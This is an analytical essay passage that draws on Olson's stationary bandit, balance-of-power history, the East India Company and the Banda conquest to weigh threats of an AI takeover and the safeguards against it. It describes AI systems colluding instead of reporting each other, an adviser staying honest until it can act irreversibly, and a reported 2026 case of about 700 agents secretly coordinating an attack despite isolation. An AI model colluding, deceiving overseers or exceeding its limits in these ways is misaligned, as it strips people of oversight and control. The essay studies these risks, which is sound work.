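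Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asked why Chinese villagers in the 1920s apparently preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who robbed them continually, to bandits who robbed them and left. Feng was known for using his army against bandits. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, but a "stationary bandit", who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, can collect more in the long run if his subjects have a reason to produce. Olson says such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the territory because he gets a share of whatever it produces.

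A small example shows how this limits taxes. Suppose that a country's output is 100(1 − *t*), where *t* is the tax rate, so people produce 100 units if there is no tax and nothing if the ruler takes everything. Suppose also that the ruler owns a share *s* of the businesses and so receives that share of whatever is left after tax. (This *s* is different from the one in Thompson's game.) The ruler's income is:

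100(1 − *t*)[*t* + *s*(1 − *t*)]

It is highest when *t* = (1 − 2*s*)/(2(1 − *s*)), as long as *s* is no more than a half. This gives the following results:

| Ruler's share of the businesses | Best tax rate for the ruler | Output | Ruler's total income | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A ruler who owns no businesses sets the tax rate at 50 per cent, because a rate of 60 per cent would cut output to 40 and his income to 24. A ruler who owns half of them does best by not taxing at all. Olson used this logic to explain why a democratic majority should tax less than a dictator, since high taxes reduce what its members earn in the market. McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a majority with a large enough share of market income takes nothing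 from the minority, as in the last row.

Now suppose that machines do all the work and output stays at 100 whatever the tax rate. The ruler's income becomes 100[*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*], which rises until *t* reaches 1. A ruler who owns half the businesses now takes everything, because the only reason to charge no tax before was that taxes made people less willing to work.

In that version people still own some of the machines, so they have an income to lose. If the ruler owns all the machines, people produce nothing it can tax, but they still use land and electricity. Even people who do produce something may not be worth keeping. In the first row of the table, the ruler gets 25 units from its subjects. If it could get 30 by giving their land and electricity to machines, it would be better off without them. Olson compared a stationary bandit to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them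 water. The comparison fits this case too, because ranchers also slaughter cattle and may sell the herd if they could earn more by growing wheat on the land.

Thompson replies that people might remain useful even to an ASI that was better than them at everything. It might prefer to leave zinc to humans and use its computing power for something harder, such as interstellar engineering. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a surgeon who types quickly still employs a typist. It gives the ASI a reason to trade with people if computing power is scarce and what people produce is worth more to the ASI than the resources they use up. The principle doesn't guarantee that people will produce that much.

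Thompson's inequality has the same weak point. He assumes that the ASI's income falls after it robs people, because they have less reason to work. If machines could do the work instead and keep that income at 40 tonnes a year, *s* would equal *T* in his formula, and the ASI would skim only if δ were at least 1, which no amount of patience could achieve.

### Patience and credit

These models depend heavily on the ruler's patience. Olson notes that a ruler with little time left gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield while he is in power. If a factory is worth 100 units and pays 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last five years will take it. Thompson thinks an ASI would be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that researchers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals might create a roving bandit instead.

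But an ASI that expects to exist for a long time may not expect to stay in power. If it thinks a rival will overthrow it next year, it has reason to take what it can now. The competition that protects people in one of Thompson's games could therefore undermine the patience that protects them in another. Patience could also harm people, because a patient ASI would be more willing to spend years building machines to replace its human subjects.

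In Thompson's last game, the ASI gets only one chance to take zinc, so the future gives it no reason for restraint. People move first, and they produce only enough to live on because the ASI would steal any surplus. The ASI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, and the little they have isn't worth taking. It can ignore them, or it can pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later. It pays if the extra value of trade over ignoring them makes up for the delay. If trade is worth 80 units to it and ignoring them and looking elsewhere is worth 60, it pays as long as it values later delivery at least 75 per cent as much as immediate delivery.

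Thompson adapted this game from a study of bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa. He presents it as his bleakest scenario, but in his model, people whom the ASI pays in advance get higher payoffs than people whom a patient ASI taxes. They do so well because the ASI in this game can't seize the mine and work it with machines, or force people to dig. Thompson discusses enslavement elsewhere and argues that a patient ASI would at least keep its slaves productive.

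He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions: people can't punish the ASI, they can't escape to a rival, and the ASI is short-sighted. This makes catastrophe sound less likely than it should, because the first two conditions aren't independent. If an ASI became much stronger than everyone else, people could no longer punish it or escape it. And once machines could replace people, the ASI wouldn't have to be short-sighted to take everything.

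Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), is that Olson treats dictators as profit maximisers. The post gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both caused enormous famines in countries whose output they had good reason to want. A true paperclip maximiser would probably behave more like Olson's bandit than Stalin did. But safety would then depend on the ASI being coherent, whereas Grace suggested that incoherence might be part of what makes corporations safe.

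*How to think about democracy and autocracy in 2023* points out that Olson's majority doesn't have to tax everyone at the same rate and could instead seize everything the minority owns. A dictator can't do this to all his subjects because he can't farm a million acres by himself, but a majority of a million and one farmers could take the minority's million acres and each farm two acres instead of one. An ASI would be worse for us than either, since it could have the single will of a dictator and, by copying itself, as many workers as a majority.

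Having many rulers isn't necessarily safer than having one. Olson's worst case is uncoordinated theft by bandits who can all rob the same people, because each knows that the others will take whatever he leaves. Similarly, Olson argues that a lobby whose clients earn 1 per cent of the national income can gain from taking another dollar until that dollar costs the country a hundred, since its clients bear only 1 per cent of the damage. In Thompson's scenario, competition helps because each ASI controls its own area and keeps the others out. If a hundred ASIs raided the same towns, none would have a monopolist's reason to spare them or any need to persuade people to stay.

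### Whether the rivals would stay rivals

The cat-food company fails because everyone else opposes it. Critics of the argument from competition doubt that AI systems would oppose each other so reliably. If most AI firms use a handful of underlying models, as Kolt expects, the firms may not be independent competitors. If those models secretly shared a goal, their copies would have little reason to report each other.

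Having AI systems watch each other is a much weaker safeguard if they all make the same decision. Suppose that a plot needs 100 participants and that each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 700 participants it falls below 0.1 per cent, so large conspiracies would almost always fail. If the participants are copies that all make the same decision, the chance that nobody reports the plot is 99 per cent, however many there are.

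Humans also collude, and the optimists suggest identifying models that scheme together and barring them from the economy. This could work well if some of them were detected early. It would also help if an AI system couldn't trust its own helpers. Thompson cites a paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that a paperclip maximiser might hold back from seizing everything because it would have to delegate the job to other AIs that it might not be able to control.

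AI systems may stop competing even without a shared goal or any communication. In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let simple pricing programs learn by trial and error what to charge. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without sending each other messages. They learned to punish a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again. These were small artificial markets, and real ones change faster and have more sellers, but the result shows that collusion doesn't require sophisticated plotting. The language-model agents that divided up markets in more recent experiments were far more capable than these programs.

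METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. This is good evidence that large numbers of agents can work together in ways their developer has forbidden. It is weaker evidence that rival agents would cooperate, because these agents all came from one company and had no obvious reason to compete.

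People would also have to know which AI system to believe. Suppose two AI advisers agree about everything anyone can check in the next three months but disagree about what a new law will do in five years. The optimists would ask both to forecast the years in between. If those forecasts differ, people can wait and see which was right, and advisers that keep getting it wrong will lose their clients.

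This works for ordinary mistakes, and quite well for small lies. It works much less well for an adviser that is honest until it has a chance to do something irreversible. An embezzler can keep a perfect record for twenty years so that people will trust him with the money. If the two advisers understand the consequences of the law far better than any human, people may not know which intermediate forecasts to ask for.

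Perhaps the most serious reply is that AI systems could compete fiercely and still agree to exclude people. Competing firms would unite against a company that tried to steal everything, including their property, but they wouldn't necessarily object to a new rule that only AI systems could own land. American law before the Civil War protected property carefully, but it treated enslaved people as property. Slave owners who competed in the cotton market still defended slavery together.

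The optimists answer that strong groups usually leave weaker ones alone. Lawyers have never conspired to write contracts that transfer everyone else's wealth to lawyers. Instead, they charge high fees and keep outsiders from practising law, which is safer and easier to organise. Pensioners produce little, yet workers don't confiscate their savings.

These examples are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Lawyers are a small minority who would lose a fight with everyone else. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many have parents they love, but AI systems will not become human pensioners. Conspirators would also find it unusually easy to organize around the difference between humans and AI systems. A plot against green-eyed people born in January, by contrast, would fail because nobody thinks of them as a group and they have friends and relatives throughout society.

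Still, excluding people might be dangerous for some AI systems. A weak AI firm that helped abolish human property rights would have reason to fear losing its own. Madison thought this kind of uncertainty leads even the strong to accept a government that protects everyone. The uncertainty would restrain AI firms most if none could be sure of staying strong.

### Balances of power in history

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether states counterbalance one another. According to balance-of-power theory, a state that threatens to dominate the rest will provoke them to arm or form alliances against it. The best-known examples come from modern Europe, including the coalitions that defeated Louis XIV and Napoleon.

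Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) took up the question on a larger scale in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), has eight case studies, mostly from outside modern Europe, including failures of balancing. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, published on Duck of Minerva, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory can't survive the evidence. A weaker version might survive if it still held that states feel pressure to respond to each other's power but no longer predicted that a balance will result.

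*The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007), the book's chapter on China, covers one of the clearest failures of balancing. Seven major states had competed for more than two centuries, and some of them allied against Qin, the strongest, several times, but the alliances didn't last. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the other six one after another. Qi, the last to fall, had stood by while Qin defeated the rest.

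Each of those states could hope that another would do the fighting, and delay made resistance harder because a conqueror can use what it conquers. Suppose seven states start equal and one of them adds the full strength of each state it defeats. After two conquests it has three-sevenths of the total, and the remaining four could still beat it together. After the third it is stronger than all the others combined. A coalition against a fast-growing AI system would also have to act before the system became stronger than all its members combined. The members might have much less time to notice the system's growth, and they would have to trust each other enough to act before the danger was obvious.

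A balance among the strong can also hold without helping the weak. In the 1880s no European power could dominate the others, and in the following decades they divided up almost all of Africa. Delegates from fourteen states met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules, such as requiring a state that claimed a new stretch of African coast to notify the others. No African ruler had a seat at the conference. Europeans controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870, and by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent.

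Rivalry made the partition of Africa faster, because each government feared that another would take whatever it left. It also helped King Leopold II of Belgium gain the Congo, since the larger powers would rather see it go to a minor king who promised free trade than to a rival. Leopold's agents then used hostages, mutilation and killing to force the inhabitants to gather rubber. Britain and France nearly went to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, but they settled the dispute by agreeing on a boundary between their territories, without giving the people who lived there any say.

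Rivalry can also fail to check power when an outsider exploits divisions among the people it is conquering, as happened in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed there in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, too few to defeat the Aztec Empire on their own. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought him at first but then became his ally, and some of the Aztecs' discontented subjects joined him too. By the time the capital fell in 1521, most of the army attacking it was indigenous, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. The Tlaxcalans received some privileges for their help, but they too became subjects of the Spanish crown.

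Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, just 168, when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and epidemics had probably already weakened the empire. Peoples the Incas had conquered supplied Pizarro with soldiers and porters.

These allies acted reasonably. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to hate the Aztecs and could not have known what would follow. A company that is losing to a competitor, or a government that is losing a war, could similarly have good reasons to give an AI system more power than anyone would otherwise want it to have. The comparison has limits, because disease did much of the damage in the Americas and the Spaniards could call on an empire for reinforcements. But it suggests that human rivalries could make an AI takeover easier.

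Rivalry among the Spanish invaders did not save the Aztec or Inca empires. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of its men. In Peru, Pizarro's faction fought a civil war against the faction of his former partner, Diego de Almagro, whom it executed in 1538. Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541. The fighting helped a small Inca state hold out in the mountains for a while but did not restore the empire.

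### When rivalry protects outsiders

Weaker parties have sometimes done better. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into its central region, because both preferred a neutral neighbour to a shared border. Siam remained independent, though it lost outlying territory to both. The Ethiopian emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles from European countries that were competing for influence, and his army defeated the Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

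Both countries had governments that could negotiate and armies that could make conquest difficult. Their neighbours also had more to lose from a rival's success than to gain from a joint conquest. Much of Africa met neither condition, because the Europeans could divide it easily. Rivalry among AI systems would likewise protect people best if people could still help one side or obstruct another, and if the AI systems had no easy way to split what people own.

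Olson's account of England suggests a more lasting kind of protection. After the civil wars of the seventeenth century, no group was strong enough to defeat all the others. In 1689 their leaders settled for a Parliament that included them all, and they protected themselves from one another with independent courts and a Bill of Rights. Few people could vote at first, but the right later spread. Olson attributes this settlement partly to the groups living mixed together. If each leader could have ruled a region of his own, the stalemate might have produced several small dictatorships.

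People would therefore be safer if AI systems relied on the same courts and property laws as humans, and couldn't weaken human rights without weakening their own. This is a good reason to take the optimists' idea of a shared economy seriously. But laws can distinguish between humans and AI systems, just as American law once distinguished between free people and slaves. A shared legal system protects people only if the strongest parties can't rewrite it for their own benefit, or if enough of them would lose by doing so.

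The AI systems would also have to be real rivals. Models that separate developers had trained on different data and for different purposes would be less likely to share a hidden goal than a thousand copies of one model. People would have to be able to check the systems' work, so that an honest system could prove to them that another was lying. No system could be allowed to become powerful enough to defeat all the others combined. Developers and governments can influence all three conditions while they still decide which models to train and how much computing power each one gets. After that, they would have to hope that the AI systems had their own reasons to preserve the balance.

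## The joint-stock company as a precedent

The English East India Company began as a group of London merchants and ended up ruling most of India with its own army. The British state then took control of the company in stages. This history therefore seems to support both alarm and calm about AI.

### Permanent capital

A joint-stock company divides its capital into shares that people can sell, and it continues to exist when its investors die or leave. The East India Company acquired these features gradually. Elizabeth I granted its first charter on 31 December 1600, with a monopoly of English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. A charter of 1609 gave it perpetual succession, so it kept its name, property and debts when its members changed.

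For its first half-century, the East India Company raised money for a fixed number of years and then had to return it. Jennings (2024), in *The English East India Company's Transition to a Permanent Capital, 1600-1685*, explains that this suited investors because they knew when they could leave, and because the directors had to keep their trust in order to raise more money soon after. But a firm that has to sell everything within a few years has little reason to build a fort, which is expensive and hard to sell.

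In 1657 the Company launched a stock that it never wound up. Historians have often credited a charter from Oliver Cromwell with making the capital permanent, but that charter is lost. *The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital* points out that the terms of the 1657 stock included a right to withdraw, and argues that the Company probably locked in the money through an internal agreement in March 1665. In 1698 the Company lent its entire share capital to the Crown. The Crown could in theory repay the loan, but in practice the capital was permanent.

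The change also protected the Company from its shareholders' debts, which Jennings (2025) calls "strong entity shielding". If a shareholder went bankrupt, his creditors could take his shares, but they couldn't make the Company sell a ship to pay them.

Permanent capital took away one of the investors' main controls over the directors. The stock of 1657 had about £370,000 of paid-in capital. Suppose that investors who held a quarter of it objected to a plan for a new fort. Under the old system, they could refuse to subscribe to the next stock, which would leave the directors with about £277,500 unless they found other investors. With permanent capital, the objectors could only sell their shares, and the directors would still have £370,000. *The Transition to Locked In Capital in the First Public Corporations* describes losing the threat to withdraw as the drawback of locking capital in. Shareholders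 could still vote in the annual election of directors, but that required a majority, whereas each investor had previously been able to take out his own money.

Jennings finds it hard to imagine the Company becoming a colonial and military power without permanent capital, but adds that permanent capital wasn't enough by itself. The Company's first big war supports the second point. In 1686 it attacked the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

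### From trading posts to an empire

In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Company mostly shipped silver to Asia and brought back Indian cloth and Chinese tea. Bowen, in *The Business of Empire*, says few people in it wanted territory. It had small coastal settlements at Bombay, Madras and Calcutta, and its shareholders collected their dividends and took little interest in how the directors earned them. In the 1740s, war between Britain and France spread to India, and both countries' companies began to raise larger armies there.

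In 1756 Siraj-ud-daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured Calcutta. Robert Clive, one of the Company's officers, retook the city and defeated the nawab at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 3,000 men and the nawab about 50,000, but most of the nawab's army never fought. One of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to stand aside in return for the throne. The Company lost fewer than thirty men and then installed Mir Jafar as nawab, so he owed it his position.

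The Company won a harder battle at Buxar in 1764, against an alliance that included the Mughal emperor. In 1765 the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Bowen puts contemporary estimates of this income at between £2 million and £4 million a year. The Company could now buy cloth in Bengal with local tax revenue instead of silver from London. It could also pay for more soldiers to conquer more territory, which it could then tax.

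By 1803 the East India Company had taken Delhi, the Mughal capital, and by 1818 it had defeated the Marathas, its last major rivals in central and western India. According to an 1833 calculation, it had 93.7 million subjects, who paid about £22.7 million a year in tax, or roughly five shillings each.

The directors in London had opposed most of this expansion. In 1767 the Company's secretary, Robert James, assured the House of Commons: "We don't want conquest and power; it is commercial interest only we look for." Bowen reports that people in London kept saying such things for years as they tried to stop their own officials from starting wars.

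Writers often illustrate the Company's reach by comparing its small head office with its large army. Open's *The First Predator* notes that the head office had only 35 permanent employees after a hundred years, but that was around 1700, when the Company had no empire. Holloway, a less scholarly source, gives 159 permanent staff in London in 1785. London Lives' *British East India Company* counts more than 3,670 employees in Britain in 1801, including dock and warehouse workers. History Hit's *20 Facts About The East India Company* puts the army at about 200,000 soldiers in 1803, while National Geographic gives a peak of 260,000. Both say the Company's army was twice the size of Britain's.

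Even on the fairest comparison, the Company had more than fifty soldiers in India for each employee at home. A much smaller group set its policy. In *People*, Bowen (2009) describes 24 directors, with their officers and clerks, managing a firm owned by several thousand shareholders.

### How the Company won

The Company had good artillery and well-drilled infantry, but Indian rulers soon copied both. Its more lasting advantage was probably money. The Jagat Seths, the leading bankers of Bengal, had financed the province's rulers, but they joined the plot against Siraj-ud-daula because they had fallen out with him. Later, Indian bankers lent to the Company because it had a large income and usually repaid its debts, so it could pay its soldiers regularly, which many of its rivals couldn't.

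Most of those soldiers were Indian. About 2,100 of Clive's 3,000 men at Plassey were sepoys, Indian infantry under British officers, and Indians remained the great majority of the army. They joined for much the same reasons as soldiers elsewhere, including steady pay, a pension and status. The Company therefore depended on Indians' cooperation, which some people find reassuring, but it could buy that cooperation with taxes it took from other Indians. It didn't have to treat the whole population well, as long as it treated its soldiers and bankers better than its rivals did.

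The company also rarely faced all its opponents at once. Hyderabad and the Marathas helped it against the southern state of Mysore in the early 1790s, and the Marathas later had to face it without Mysore. Similarly, the last states to resist Qin had faced a conqueror enlarged by earlier victories. Mughal authority had been breaking down for decades, so there was no strong central power to organise a common defence.

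Some rulers gave up their independence by treaty. A prince who feared his neighbours would accept a force of Company troops and agree to pay for it. This protected him but left him dependent on soldiers who took orders from the Company. If he fell behind with the payments, the Company could demand land instead. In this way it took about half of Awadh, a rich state in northern India, in 1801.

None of this required superhuman intelligence. An AI system with money and a reputation for keeping its promises could make similar offers, and people might have good reasons to accept them, as Cortés's allies did. But the Company's methods worked slowly and left plenty of evidence, so they are a better guide to a slow takeover than to one that happens within days.

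### Employees the directors could not control

A letter took about six months to get from London to Calcutta by sea. An official who asked the directors for permission might wait more than a year for an answer, and a war could be over by then. The directors therefore had to give their officials much freedom, and could usually punish disobedience only afterwards.

They also paid badly. In the early eighteenth century, a junior clerk earned £5 a year, on the understanding that he could trade within Asia on his own account. This private trade helped the Company attract ambitious recruits at little cost, and ships' captains seeking their own profits sometimes found new markets. But it also gave every official a second goal, which could conflict with the Company's.

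After Plassey, the conflict became much worse. The Mughals had exempted the Company's exports from customs duties, but its officials now used the exemption for their private trade inside Bengal, in goods such as salt and tobacco, and undercut local merchants who had to pay. Mir Qasim, whom the Company had put on the throne in place of Mir Jafar, complained to no effect. In 1763 he abolished the duties for everyone, which ended the officials' advantage. The Company's council in Calcutta, whose members were also private traders, went to war with him. That war led to Buxar and to the *diwani*, so the Company became the effective ruler of Bengal partly because its employees wanted to keep trading duty-free.

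They also took "presents" from the rulers they installed. Clive received £234,000 after Plassey. The Spectator's *William Dalrymple has nailed the East India Company for what it was* (2019) puts the presents reported in a parliamentary inquiry at £210 million over eight years, apparently in today's money. In 1773 the House of Commons found that Clive had taken the money, but then resolved that he had rendered "great and meritorious services to his country", and he kept his fortune.

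The directors eventually got better control over their officials. They banned large presents in the 1760s, and from 1786 the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, raised salaries and stopped revenue officials from trading privately. These reforms reduced corruption considerably. But by then the officials had acquired an empire that the directors didn't want but weren't willing to give up.

This complicates any comparison with an AI that pursues one goal too well. The Company's goal was profit, and its directors had good reason to think that conquest would reduce it. The expansion owed at least as much to incoherence as to the pursuit of profit, because officials in India had their own goals and could act on them before London could object. AI developers could end up in the directors' position if they give their systems broad instructions and can't check the systems' actions in time. But AI systems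 wouldn't necessarily want personal fortunes, as the officials did, so this part of the comparison holds only if the systems turn out to have aims their developers didn't intend.

### Famine and rescue

The rains failed in Bengal in 1768 and 1769, and famine followed in 1769 and 1770. Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*, gives estimates ranging from 1 million to 10 million deaths, or between one in thirty and one in three of the about 30 million people in the affected area. The highest figure goes back to an official guess that a third of the population had died. Nobody took a census, and it would have been hard to tell whether people missing from a region had died or fled.

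The Company didn't cause the drought, and it made some attempt to import grain and stop hoarding. But it went on collecting taxes. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the new governor of Bengal, told the directors that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, despite the deaths and the loss of cultivated land. He explained that officials had kept the revenue up by force. In many villages, survivors had to make up the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

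Olson's theory of bandits makes this surprising. The Company held Bengal securely and could expect to exist indefinitely, so it had good reason to keep its taxpayers alive and productive. But the people who made its decisions had shorter time horizons. Officials hoped to go home rich within a few years and risked dying from the climate before then. Shareholders could sell as soon as the share price rose, and they had pushed the dividend up from 6 per cent to 12.5 per cent between 1766 and 1771. The Company had a stake in Bengal's long-term wellbeing, although Tucker, in *The East India Company*, quotes the historian William Dalrymple's view that it had none. Hardly anyone who acted for the Company shared that stake. An immortal AI system might likewise act impatiently if it worked through agents that were judged on short-term results.

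The Company's own finances collapsed soon afterwards. Its share price had risen on hopes of Bengal's wealth and peaked in 1769. Military costs then grew faster than income, unsold tea piled up in its warehouses, and a credit crisis in 1772 left it unable to borrow enough. It asked the government for help and received a £1.4 million loan in 1773. Parliament also made the tea easier to sell in America, where colonists in Boston threw a shipment into the harbour.

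### How Parliament took control

The loan gave Parliament a chance to impose conditions. It took most of the next century to finish the job:

| Year | What changed | Years since Plassey |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The Regulating Act created a governor-general and council for Bengal and a supreme court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India about revenue and war | 16 |
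| 1784 | Pitt's India Act set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could overrule the directors on political and military matters | 27 |
| 1813 | The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India | 56 |
| 1833 | It lost its monopoly of trade with China and stopped trading, but continued to govern India | 76 |
| 1858 | The Crown took over the government of India | 101 |

The first of these laws worked badly. Hastings had one of five votes on the new council, and colleagues who opposed nearly everything he did could outvote him. The second gave Parliament control of the Company by giving ministers real power. It also declared conquest in India "repugnant" to the nation's wish, honour and policy, but the Company went on to defeat Mysore, take Delhi and break the Marathas. Lord Wellesley, the governor-general who did most to enlarge the empire, lost the confidence of both the directors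 and the government and left in 1805, but Britain kept most of what he had conquered.

Part of the explanation is that many influential people profited from the Company. Officials who returned rich from India bought seats in Parliament. From 1767 the government took £400,000 a year from the Company, until the Company could no longer pay. *Era of gentlemanly capitalism secured jewel in the crown*, a Times Higher Education review of Bowen's book, reports his finding that a growing number of British people came to depend on the Company. Regulators who benefit from a harmful institution may be more interested in taking it over than in ending the harm.

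The Company still faced serious opposition. Adam Smith attacked its monopoly, and the politician Edmund Burke led the prosecution of Hastings for misrule in a trial that lasted from 1788 to 1795. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings. Robins finds these struggles inspiring because the Company's contemporaries saw what was wrong with it and tried to hold it accountable, but he thinks the needs of empire prevailed over ethics.

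The change of master was a limited improvement for Bengal. Officials became more honest and outright plunder declined, though Cornwallis also shut Indians out of the senior posts. Bowen notes that historians still disagree about how deeply the change of rulers affected Indian society and the economy. The Company later promoted the sale of Indian opium in China, where the trade was illegal. When it stopped trading in 1833, Parliament guaranteed its shareholders a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year, paid out of Indian taxes. They received it until the Company was dissolved in 1874.

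Crown rule didn't end mass famine either. The famine of 1876 to 1878, mostly in southern and western India, killed between 5.6 million and 9.6 million people nearly twenty years after the Company lost power. Again, drought was the immediate cause, and a government that the victims couldn't vote out decided how much relief to give.

The calm reading is therefore correct that the state won. Britain brought the most powerful company in history under control, and British liberties survived, though many people in the 1770s had doubted they would. But Parliament acted for Britain's benefit, and Indians didn't regain control of their own government until 1947, 190 years after Plassey.

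### The Banda Islands

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, shows how much worse such a company could treat people it didn't need. The Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, were then the world's only source of nutmeg. The company wanted a monopoly, but the islanders kept selling to other buyers, including the English. Negotiations broke down in 1609, when islanders ambushed and killed the Dutch commander.

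In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded with a fleet, Dutch soldiers and Japanese mercenaries. About 15,000 people lived on the islands, and by the end of the year some 14,000 had been killed or enslaved or had fled, though the sources don't allow a reliable count of each group. The company then divided the land into plantations, which Dutch colonists ran with slave labour from elsewhere. It kept the islands until the end of the eighteenth century.

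The English company in Bengal and the Dutch company in Banda both had ordinary commercial goals. The English company wanted taxes, which only a living population could pay, while the Dutch company wanted nutmeg trees, which people other than the islanders could tend. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would predict the difference in how the companies treated local people, since the islanders lost their protection once the Dutch company could replace them. Replacing them in 1621 took an invasion and a supply of slaves, but machines might make replacing people less expensive.

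### Commercial aims that turn into rule

Some people who fear an AI takeover see the English East India Company as a model for how one could happen. In their account, the company had narrow commercial goals, but it gained leverage over the places where it traded and drifted into governing them long before the British state formally ruled there. An AI system might similarly start by managing logistics, trade or finance. If it came to control the information, money and enforcement on which a society depends, it could end up in charge without a coup.

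The old authorities stayed in place after the East India Company took power in Bengal. After 1765 the Company collected Bengal's taxes in the emperor's name, and a nawab still sat on the throne. Thomas Pownall, a writer on empire, dismissed this as the "fiction of a nabob" and said that the merchant had become the sovereign. Anyone who looked only at the formal constitution would have missed the change. People could also miss a transfer of power to AI if existing institutions formally stayed in place.

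The phrase "without a dramatic coup" is a less convincing description of what happened in India. Plassey was a coup, and Buxar was a battle between armies. The East India Company's commercial position gave it the opportunity and the money to take power, but it did so by force and bribery. An AI system that ran a country's logistics would still have to get people to obey it, and the Company's history suggests that this step may be visible when it happens.

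The Company is also an extreme case. Bowen says no commercial body has ever extended its reach so far. England chartered many other trading companies, and most of them never ruled anyone. Commercial organisations hardly ever turn into governments. But one such AI system could be enough to cause the harm people worry about if it were powerful and nobody could remove it, so the rarity of the case is less comforting than it would be for an ordinary risk.

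### Speed, staff and the home state

Three features of the Company make it hard to draw conclusions about AI in either direction. First, it gained power slowly. Dalrymple dates its replacement of Mughal power to the years from 1756 to 1803, according to a Lowy Institute review. Parliament had 47 years to notice what was happening, and passed two major laws in the first 28. If an AI system gained power over a few years, a legislature that reacted as slowly as Parliament did would pass its first law after the takeover was complete. Ministers no longer wait six months for a letter, so they could react sooner, but faster communication would also help the AI system.

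The Company was also made up of people, but this restrained it less than we might hope, because it could usually find enough people who gained from serving it. In 1857, however, a large part of its Indian army rebelled after years of grievances over pay, religion and the annexation of Indian states. The rebellion ended the Company's rule but didn't free India, because Britain sent troops and put the rebellion down with the help of loyal Indian soldiers. An automated army would not provide even this late and partial check.

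Most importantly, the Company depended on a home state that it had not conquered. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, within reach of British courts. It relied on the Royal Navy to protect its ships, sometimes needed a loan, and held its privileges under a charter. From 1793 Parliament renewed that charter for twenty years at a time, and it used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to take away the Company's trading monopolies. Before the Company's capital became permanent, its investors had a similar power over its directors.

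Rostcheck, who also looks to corporate history for lessons about AI, describes charters as a "containment mechanism". Early American states chartered companies for a single purpose and a limited period, so a company formed to build a bridge dissolved once the bridge was built. In the nineteenth century, businesses escaped these limits by using trusts, which had longer lives and broader purposes. Charters could also grant dangerous powers. The East India Company's charter allowed it to "wage war". Still, permission that lapses unless somebody renews it seems a useful idea for AI. The developer would have to show that a system should go on running, and the permission would lapse even if nobody noticed a crisis. As with the Company's charter, this would work only while the government could enforce a refusal to renew.

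People who are reassured by the Company's defeat usually compare humanity to Parliament, which is reasonable at present because AI developers need licences, electricity, chips and customers, some of which governments can withhold. But Bengal had no such leverage over the Company in the same years. It had no vote in the charter debates, its bankers and soldiers were already working for the Company, and the only authority that could overrule the Company was thousands of miles away and had interests of its own. If AI systems stopped needing what governments can withhold, people everywhere would be in Bengal's position, but without even a distant authority that could overrule the AI systems.

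## Industrialisation as a precedent

Nobody was in charge of the industrial revolution, whereas the East India Company had directors who could meet, vote and send orders, even if their officials in India sometimes ignored them. Industrialisation came from inventors, mill owners, bankers and railway companies who each pursued their own plans, and in little more than a century it changed how most people in Britain worked and lived. It therefore looks like a case of impersonal systems changing the world faster than people could steer the change.

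### A singularity in the past

Cosma Shalizi, who later wrote about AI with Farrell, argues in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He finds that the nineteenth century had everything futurists expect of a singularity, including technology that defied prediction and a bewildering change in how people lived and thought. It also produced vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people, namely markets and modern bureaucracies. These kept drawing in more of the world, and he thinks they treat people as disposable, even the people who make them up.

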